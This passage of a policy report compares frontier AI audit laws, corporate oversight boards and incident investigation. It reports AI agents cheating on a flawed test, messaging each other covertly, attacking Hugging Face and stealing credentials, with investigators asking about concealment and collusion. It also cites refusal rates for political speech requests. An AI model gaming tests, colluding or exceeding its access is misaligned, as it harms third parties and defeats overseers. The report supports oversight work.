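The version of New York's RAISE Act in force after the amending bill, S.8828, does not require an outside audit. Accounts of the act conflict because an early version of the bill included an annual one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audit an obligation "with no analog in California or New York law". Two other law firms' comparisons agree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audit as a feature that sets Illinois apart from the amended RAISE Act, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond both earlier state laws.

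### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, and it has not become law. Its compliance audit provision copies much of the Illinois wording but improves on it in one respect, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. This would stop companies from promising almost nothing, though they could still promise only the minimum. The bill is inconsistent about whether the department sees redacted material. One clause gives it access to a redacted audit report, while another requires companies to send it unredacted copies of whatever they redact.

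The largest developers would also need an adequacy assessment from an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a license, an auditor would propose its own tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The department would have to find every part of the proposal adequate.

The company would choose and hire one of the licensed organizations, which would deliver an assessment at least every six months. Each assessment would go to the company and the department at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the wording before the government saw it. The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond to the recommended fixes, and the organization would then have seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the company would have to send the department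 a report that included the organization's opinion.

The bill does not directly require the company to make the fixes, although the department's regulations could. But if the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. No other scheme in the table directly links an audit finding to a power to stop a model. This power raises e in the earlier inequality, and it works even when the possible damage is more than the company could pay.

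The standard for adequate safeguards is weak. A model's anticipated benefits need only outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with expected benefits of $500 billion and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion. Most people would not accept a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster, and those who bore the damage might get few of the benefits. Estimates of the benefits and risk would also be highly uncertain, and the company would supply much of the evidence.

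Fines would be heavier than in Illinois because each day of a violation counts separately. Suppose a company saves $20 million by committing a violation, with a 10% chance of being caught and a 50% chance of being fined if caught. At $1 million a day, the expected fine would equal the saving after 400 days (0.10 × 0.5 × $400 million = $20 million). If detection and punishment were certain, it would equal the saving after 20 days.

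### What changed between June and July

An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan. It would have required one licensed organization to check both compliance and adequacy at every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue would have needed both checks. Under the July bill, it would need only the compliance audit, because its $3 billion in revenue over three years is below the threshold for the largest developers.

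The July bill would also require compliance audits of some companies that the draft and the Illinois act leave out, such as a start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $100 million. This is sensible, since a model can be dangerous before its developer earns much money.

Other changes make the adequacy assessment stronger. The June draft's section on audits did not require the reports to be published, while the July bill requires publication of a redacted version. Under the draft, an organization would have lost its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Under the July bill, it could keep the license if it had identified the flaw and recommended a sufficient fix that the company failed to make. This would give auditors a reason to report problems early. The draft's audit rules would have expired after three years, but the July bill's section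 on verification organizations has no expiry date.

Both versions shield licensed organizations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except when their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A negligent auditor would risk its license but would not have to compensate victims. This shield is broader than the limited protection Brundage and colleagues favor.

The shortage of auditors could delay the whole system. Adequacy assessments would become compulsory only a year after the department first licensed an organization able to do them. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the department took the full 180 days to write its licensing rules, the requirement could hardly begin before mid-2028.

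### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (some accounts instead list xAI, its AI business) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The companies promised technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards, but set no dates. Duball describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

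*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

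The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors might use. The accord also sets no date by which the auditors must complete any work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and meet the deadline even if the work was narrow or slow. OpenAI already counts its pilots, including Transluce's six-week one, as fulfilling the accord. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

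The dates still have some value because journalists can ask six companies in January whom they hired and on what terms, and a company with no answer would be embarrassed. But the answers would reveal little about whether the companies' models are safe.

### New York City's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, for certain software that employers use to score or screen job candidates. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If the software passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/50 = 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the software. But a rejected candidate could use a published ratio of 0.6 as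 evidence in a discrimination suit, which gives the employer a reason not to publish.

Few employers published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only software that carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it. Outsiders cannot tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

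Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which software it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, software vendors and employers interpreted these terms themselves. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of their calls about hiring software never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

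Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its thresholds depend on revenue and computing power, which are harder to dispute than how much a hiring decision relied on software, and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. Only a few companies are that large, so a missing report would be easy to notice. But the attorney general must still be willing to read the reports and sue, and New York City's agency has barely used its own enforcement power.

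### Europe's experience

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company complies with its legal duties and any voluntary codes it has joined. Some of the duties concern the adequacy of a platform's measures, which must be reasonable, proportionate and effective against risks such as the spread of illegal content. If the auditors' opinion is not positive, the company has a month to adopt a report explaining what it will change or why it will not.

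This mandate did produce audits, and companies published the first reports in late 2024. But the EU's rules ask each platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Without an agreed outside standard, an adequacy audit can become more like a compliance audit. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, where an independent opinion would have been especially useful.

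The Commission imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025. The fine came from an investigation the Commission had opened two years earlier, before any company had published an audit. This suggests that regulators need investigators of their own, though the audits may still have led companies to fix problems quietly.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, meaning danger on a large scale. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Companies that could not find one must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the model's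 risk.

The exception for a failed search makes sense given the shortage of evaluators, but it gives a company little reason to search hard. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to search. The evaluators test the model, not the whole company, so even a good evaluation would leave out much of what Brundage and colleagues want an auditor to see. Available evaluation reports go to the EU's AI Office, whose staff can question them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and xAI signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

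### Industry's objections

Companies often object that separate state laws will impose conflicting duties. OpenAI made this argument in 2024 against California's SB 1047. The governor vetoed the bill, which included annual audits. Levi and colleagues also warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. To address this problem, Illinois can let companies follow a federal law or guidance document instead of its own rules, if it requires equivalent incident reports and audits. The June draft in Congress would have gone further and barred states from regulating the development of AI models. The companies' objection is a fair argument for a single national audit, but a weaker one for removing state audits before a national one exists.

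Another objection is that auditors are not ready. When New York City was writing its rules, BSA, a trade group for software companies, called independent audits unfeasible because the field was new and had no standards or professional body. Interviews by Groves and colleagues later showed that this objection was partly right. Supporters reply that firms will not train auditors until somebody has to hire them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. But Illinois is not licensing auditors during that time, so cheap, careless auditors could be ready before good ones.

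Cost is a less convincing objection for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs at least $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that Illinois covers. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, and both the Illinois act and the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, address it with security rules and redactions. But companies may redact too much. The federal bill lets officials challenge redactions in an adequacy report, and the Commerce Department decides whether they are justified, while Illinois only requires companies to describe and justify their redactions.

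Some critics of regulation would rather let companies and auditors develop standards themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the White House accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois act, argues that governments let people benefit from cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards, rather than banning them or leaving them unregulated. Auditors also have a commercial reason to want rules. The accord currently lets a company hire the cheapest and least inquisitive auditor it can find. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the accord published by Federal News Network, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work.

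## Oversight boards and trusts with power over a company

An auditor can report a danger, but the managers who must act on the report also gain from a fast release. Some companies have therefore set up an oversight board, a standing body of outsiders with a defined power to review or decide. In the earlier inequality, such a board mainly raises e, the chance that a finding has consequences. If d is 0.05 and L is $500 million, raising e from 0.5 to 1 doubles the expected loss to $25 million, and skipping the $20 million safeguard no longer pays. The board has this effect only if it hears about the lapse and the company cannot ignore or dissolve it.

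### Five questions to ask about a board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, identify five choices that a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind, and its resources. They list options for each and do not prescribe one design. An outsider who wants to know how much a board can do can turn these choices into five questions:

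- Who appoints and removes the members?
- Who pays?
- What may the board examine?
- Do its decisions bind the company?
- Can the company change the rules?

The last question matters most, because a company that can rewrite a board's rules can change the answers to the other four.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and, later, Threads. The Board began work in 2020 and has the longest public record of these bodies. Its members include academics, journalists and civil society figures.

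Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trust owns a separate company that employs the Board's staff. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other founding members with them. The Board now selects candidates itself, and the trustees appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member ruled in a case. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the co-chairs have since joined the company's managers, which gives them a say over its budget and strategy.

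These are good protections, but they cover only money that Meta has already given, and Meta still decides whether to give more. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* mentions "dwindling investment", and *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* describes budget negotiations in which Meta has encouraged the Board to find other funders. The Board has not publicly announced any so far.

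A case usually starts with a user who disagrees with Meta about a post. The user must appeal to Meta first, and can go to the Board if Meta stands by its decision. Meta can also refer cases itself. A committee of Board members picks the few cases that raise hard questions or affect many people. A panel of five members studies each one, questions Meta and drafts a decision, which the full Board reviews. The Board publishes its reasons, and Meta has seven days to carry out the ruling unless doing so would break the law.

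In 2023 the Board received almost 400,000 appeals and issued more than 50 decisions, so it selects test cases rather than providing a general appeals service. Most of those decisions overturned Meta's original action, but this is weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong in general, because the Board looks for doubtful cases. The Board also has limited power over accounts. Paolo Carozza, one of its co-chairs, said in December 2025 that it was too early to know whether suspended users would ever get a regular right of appeal, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*.

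The Board's rulings on single posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta left up as newsworthy. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts, which had millions of followers, for at least six months. Meta removed the video as required but declined to suspend the accounts.

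Meta adopts many of the Oversight Board's recommendations. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 since 2021, of which 74% are implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, things it already does. This figure overstates the Board's influence because it includes work that Meta was already doing and work in progress that may never be finished. It also gives a clearer definition in a rulebook the same weight as an expensive reform. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, but a response can be a refusal. Still, some of the changes were substantial. For example, Meta started labeling content made or altered with AI, which affects far more posts than the Board could ever review.

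### January 2025 as a test of the Board's reach

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, replace them with notes written by users, and loosen its rules on hateful speech. These were among the largest changes to its content policies since the Oversight Board began, and no rule required Meta to consult the Board first.

The Board responded in April in a set of decisions on individual posts. It wrote that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure, and it asked the company to assess how the changes would affect human rights. It also upheld Meta's decisions to leave up two videos about transgender people, which some Board members thought should come down. Later that year, Meta asked the Board for advice on extending the user-written notes to other countries, after it had already decided to use them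 in the United States.

Meta's Oversight Board can hold the company to its policies much more firmly than it can influence what they are. The Board judges posts partly against rules that Meta writes, so Meta can change the outcome of future cases by changing a rule. Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that the Board's recommendations especially affected Meta's work to remove fewer posts by mistake. Meta's management also wanted this in early 2025, so it is hard to tell how much credit the Board deserves. At the end of the Board's first five years, Dawn reported that it had admitted to frustrations in its work (*Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*).

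### Has the Board taken on AI companies?

No AI company has put itself under the Board's authority. Carozza said in December 2025 that the Board had held "really preliminary" talks with some AI companies, but would not name them. The Board would probably also need approval from Meta's top executives to serve other companies, and had not received it by spring 2026.

The Oversight Board has begun to study AI products without an invitation. In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) announced a focus on AI and on young people across the industry, and the Board has since started researching chatbots for users aged 13 to 17. In July 2026 it published tests of ten models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Researchers asked the models for flyers and poems that criticized governments. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about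 countries with restrictive laws (Oversight Board, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, 2026).

The Board's tests are useful because a person in a permissive country may get less help criticizing a dictator than criticizing their own government. But anyone with an account could have run them. The Board had no right to see how the companies trained their models, and the companies don't have to respond to its findings.

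### Google's council lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Google picked the members and the topics, and the council could only advise.

The choice of members drew objections at once. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had reviewed anything.

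Google wanted the council to include a range of political views, which is a reasonable aim for a body that advises on the public interest. But it had not published a defensible method for choosing members, and nobody outside the company had any say in whether the council survived. Employees had no formal role in the council, yet they had more influence than it did.

### Axon's board and its resignations

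Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board could not block a product, but it could publish its views. In 2019, Axon followed the board's advice and kept face recognition off its body cameras.

In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a plan to let a few police forces try drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones for schools. The board had not reviewed this plan. Within days nine members, a majority of the board, had resigned and Axon had paused the project. Miles Brundage, who later proposed the audit levels described earlier, was one of the nine.

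The resignations worked, at least for a time, although Axon might have retreated anyway because other critics had also attacked the plan. They also used up the board's influence, since members can resign only once. Axon set up a new advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. An ethics board that can only advise may delay a product for years, but the company can return to the idea after the objectors have left.

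### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike Meta's, Google's and Axon's boards, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is part of the company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The trust holds one special share with no economic value and uses it to elect and remove four of the seven directors.

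When Anthropic announced an appointment, it wrote that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization, and the others are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank, and a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety.

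The empty seat raises a question about independence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who might want such a job later have a reason to stay on good terms with management, and a cooling-off period would remove that reason. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company while a trustee.

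The trustees do not run Anthropic or approve its models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus gives them no authority over daily management and strategy. If they objected to a release, they could advise against it, press the directors they had elected, or replace those directors, though there may not be time to replace them before a launch. It is also unclear whether the directors make the final decision on a release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Kevin Frazier said he had not seen an explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October.

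### Who controls Anthropic after the listing?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus for investors, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes another special share, held by a company that the seven founders own. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, which limits shareholder pressure for safety as well as for profit. The founders' share lapses if the number of founders in their company stays below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

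The trust nominally chooses four of the seven directors, a majority, but it can be sure of only three seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' choice for one designated seat, or their removal of its holder without cause, and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. If the trustees wanted to elect four directors who would postpone a risky model, and the founders' three directors opposed this, the committee could contest the designated seat, and the employees would decide whether the trust got its majority.

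Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee and so can help decide whether to challenge the trust. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board.

Employees may be good judges of such a dispute, because they know the models and many of them joined Anthropic out of concern about safety. Many also own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

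The trustees had also left one of their four board seats empty since May. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed out in October that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. With the seat empty, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, so Amodei had the deciding vote. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

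It is harder to establish whether the company can change the trust's rules. In the original design, a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who helped to create the trust described this as a safeguard for shareholders in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites the same clause to argue that the trust may have little real power. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement among several parties. But according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust's terms were still secret a month before the listing, so outsiders could not work out who would have to agree to abolish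 it.

The trust is therefore partly external. Its members come from outside the company and own no shares, but the founders helped select the first ones, Anthropic has a say in choosing their successors, and the members can act only through the company's directors.

### OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later created a commercial company, which it wanted to restructure in 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the plan if OpenAI accepted conditions. Under the October 2025 terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

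Under the agreement with California, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Neither Meta's Board nor Anthropic's trust has such direct power over a product. The board committees promised under the White House accord are to review compliance, but the accord does not give them a comparable veto.

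An internal staff advisory group first assesses each model, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough. The committee can step in, but it needs to learn of a problem early, and most of what it knows comes from the company it oversees. This makes Transluce's right to send the committee its complete report valuable.

The committee is mostly internal. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. The Foundation's wealth depends on its 26% stake in the company, so the committee would make the Foundation poorer if it stopped a profitable model. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that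 with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The attorneys general are the external part of the arrangement. They are elected officials whom OpenAI does not pay, and OpenAI cannot change the terms without their consent. It can ask for changes, and Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who would not be surprised if it did so because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The strength of the agreements depends on how willing the two state offices are to uphold them against a company with far more money and technical staff.

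### The firing of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the decision.

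The episode shows that a board's legal authority is not enough if the people a company needs can leave. The same difficulty could arise at Anthropic, where employees may also have a formal vote. Critics often cite the episode as proof that a board cannot control an AI company, but that goes too far, because the directors gave the public almost no evidence and prepared neither the staff nor the investors. A board that could point to a failed safety test might have kept more support.

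### Do these bodies constrain companies or only make them look better?

Sceptics argue that a company gets a reputation for independent oversight at a low price, while the board deals with questions that have little effect on the company's business. Meta's two gifts total $280 million, about a quarter of one percent of its revenue in 2022 alone. Meta can point to an independent body when politicians ask who checks its decisions, and it was still free to rewrite its policies in January 2025. On this view, a weak board may be worse than none because it makes legislators less inclined to act.

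Defenders reply that a company faces consequences for ignoring a board that speaks in public. Meta had to explain why it would not suspend Hun Sen, and journalists, courts and regulators can use the Board's published reasoning whether or not Meta accepts it. Axon's experience also supports their argument, since the resignations turned an abstract disagreement into a news story that customers and employees could follow.

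Both arguments fit the record, but the defense is strong only for boards that publish their reasons. It works for Meta's Board, whose binding power is narrow and whose reasons are public. It works much less well for OpenAI and Anthropic. Kolter declined in 2025 to say whether OpenAI's committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, and Anthropic's trustees have not published an account of any disagreement with management. Either body may have prevented something serious in private, but outsiders cannot tell, and a company could overrule its advice without embarrassment. The easiest improvement would be a rule requiring each body to publish its important decisions, with redactions, and allowing any member who resigns to explain why.

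The table gives the answers to the five questions for each body, and a judgment of how external it is.

| Body | Who appoints and removes members? | Who pays? | What may it examine? | Do its decisions bind? | Can the company change the rules? | How external is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Board selects; trustees appoint, and can remove for misconduct | Meta, through a trust | Selected posts and the policies behind them | On single posts, yes; on policy, no | Not the charter alone, but Meta writes the policies and decides on new funding | Largely, apart from its money |
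| Google's advisory council (2019) | Google | Google | Topics Google brought to it | No | Yes; Google closed it | In membership only |
| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon chose the first members | Axon | Products Axon told it about | No | Yes; Axon replaced it | In membership, with freedom to publish |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Terms secret before the listing; trustees own no shares | Major decisions, as an adviser | It elects four of seven directors, one subject to challenge; no veto over models | Not alone; several parties must agree | Partly |
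| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The Foundation, which owns 26% of OpenAI | Safety procedures and releases | Yes; it can stop a release | Not without the attorneys general | Slightly in membership; more through the attorneys general |

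## Independent investigation after an incident

Investigators try to establish why an incident happened and what the company involved and the rest of the industry can learn from it. An auditor might check whether a developer's test environments meet a security standard, while an investigator would try to find out how a particular AI agent escaped from its test environment, why nobody noticed, and whether rival companies have the same weakness. Investigators can therefore find faults that no auditor thought to look for, but only after those faults have caused harm or nearly done so.

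### How the NTSB works

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. It has wide investigative powers but does not regulate. This separation matters because a regulator that investigates a crash may have to judge its own earlier decisions, such as approving the aircraft.

An investigation begins with a report of the incident. Airlines must tell the NTSB about an accident immediately. AI developers have more time and discretion. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and its definition of such an incident leaves out many break-ins that injure nobody.

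The next step is to preserve the evidence. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports an argument by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who point out that aircraft operators must keep wreckage and records for the NTSB. The equivalent for AI is mostly logs, which a company may overwrite in the normal course of business and an AI agent with enough access could alter.

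Investigators need access to evidence. The NTSB can subpoena documents and question employees. It also lets the airline and the manufacturer contribute technical experts, but keeps their lawyers and insurers off the team.

Good investigators look for causes beyond the last mistake. If a pilot pulled the wrong lever, they ask why two levers looked alike and why training did not correct for it. With an AI agent, the causes may lie in its training, instructions, tools or monitoring.

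The NTSB ends its investigations with recommendations, which it cannot enforce. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those it receives, but it can refuse them. The NTSB keeps a public record of the replies and presses for action, sometimes for years. In July 2026 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

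### Reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects such near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes the names before sharing any lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years, and the FAA can still put the violation on record.

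An AI version would be harder to build. Pilots who file a report get some protection for their licenses, but AI researchers have no license to protect, and they are more likely to fear their employer than a regulator. Removing names would also protect them less, since anyone in the field could probably guess which of a handful of companies had the incident. The system might work better if companies filed the reports and received protection from regulatory fines in exchange.

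### A board without secure standing

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do for computer security what the NTSB does for transport. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it brought together government officials and private experts inside the Department of Homeland Security. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, but in 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from stealing US officials' email.

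In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees, including this board. At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, and its members never published a report. No law had established the board, so the department could dismiss its members without asking Congress.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports on a proposal in Congress that would establish such a body by law and add AI to its work. A statute would protect the body better, but not completely. The NTSB is established by statute, and President Trump still removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, though the agency continued to operate.

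### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible because of faults in the test, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face.

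The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI later found that its agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behavior to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not know it had an incident to report.

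### What METR asked for and what it got

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, METR described what it thinks a proper investigation needs. It said investigators should establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then trace the behavior to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR already had reason to want a regular process, since its report on four companies had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

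The next day METR agreed to a much narrower inquiry at OpenAI with Redwood Research. It covered seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The table compares METR's proposal with the terms described in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

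| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which OpenAI supplied |
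| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behavior | Out of scope |
| For deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The inquiry also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's plans for repairs, all subjects on which an accident investigator would normally make recommendations. Its investigators could report a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about why OpenAI had let it happen or what other companies should change.

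The inquiry's dates were reasonable for a study of one attack, but they also kept the investigators from examining whether it was part of a pattern. The inquiry formally covered 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data came from the last week. OpenAI chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then, and METR's evidence supports this. But agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and they had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman to ask why the investigators had received so little data, and when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches.

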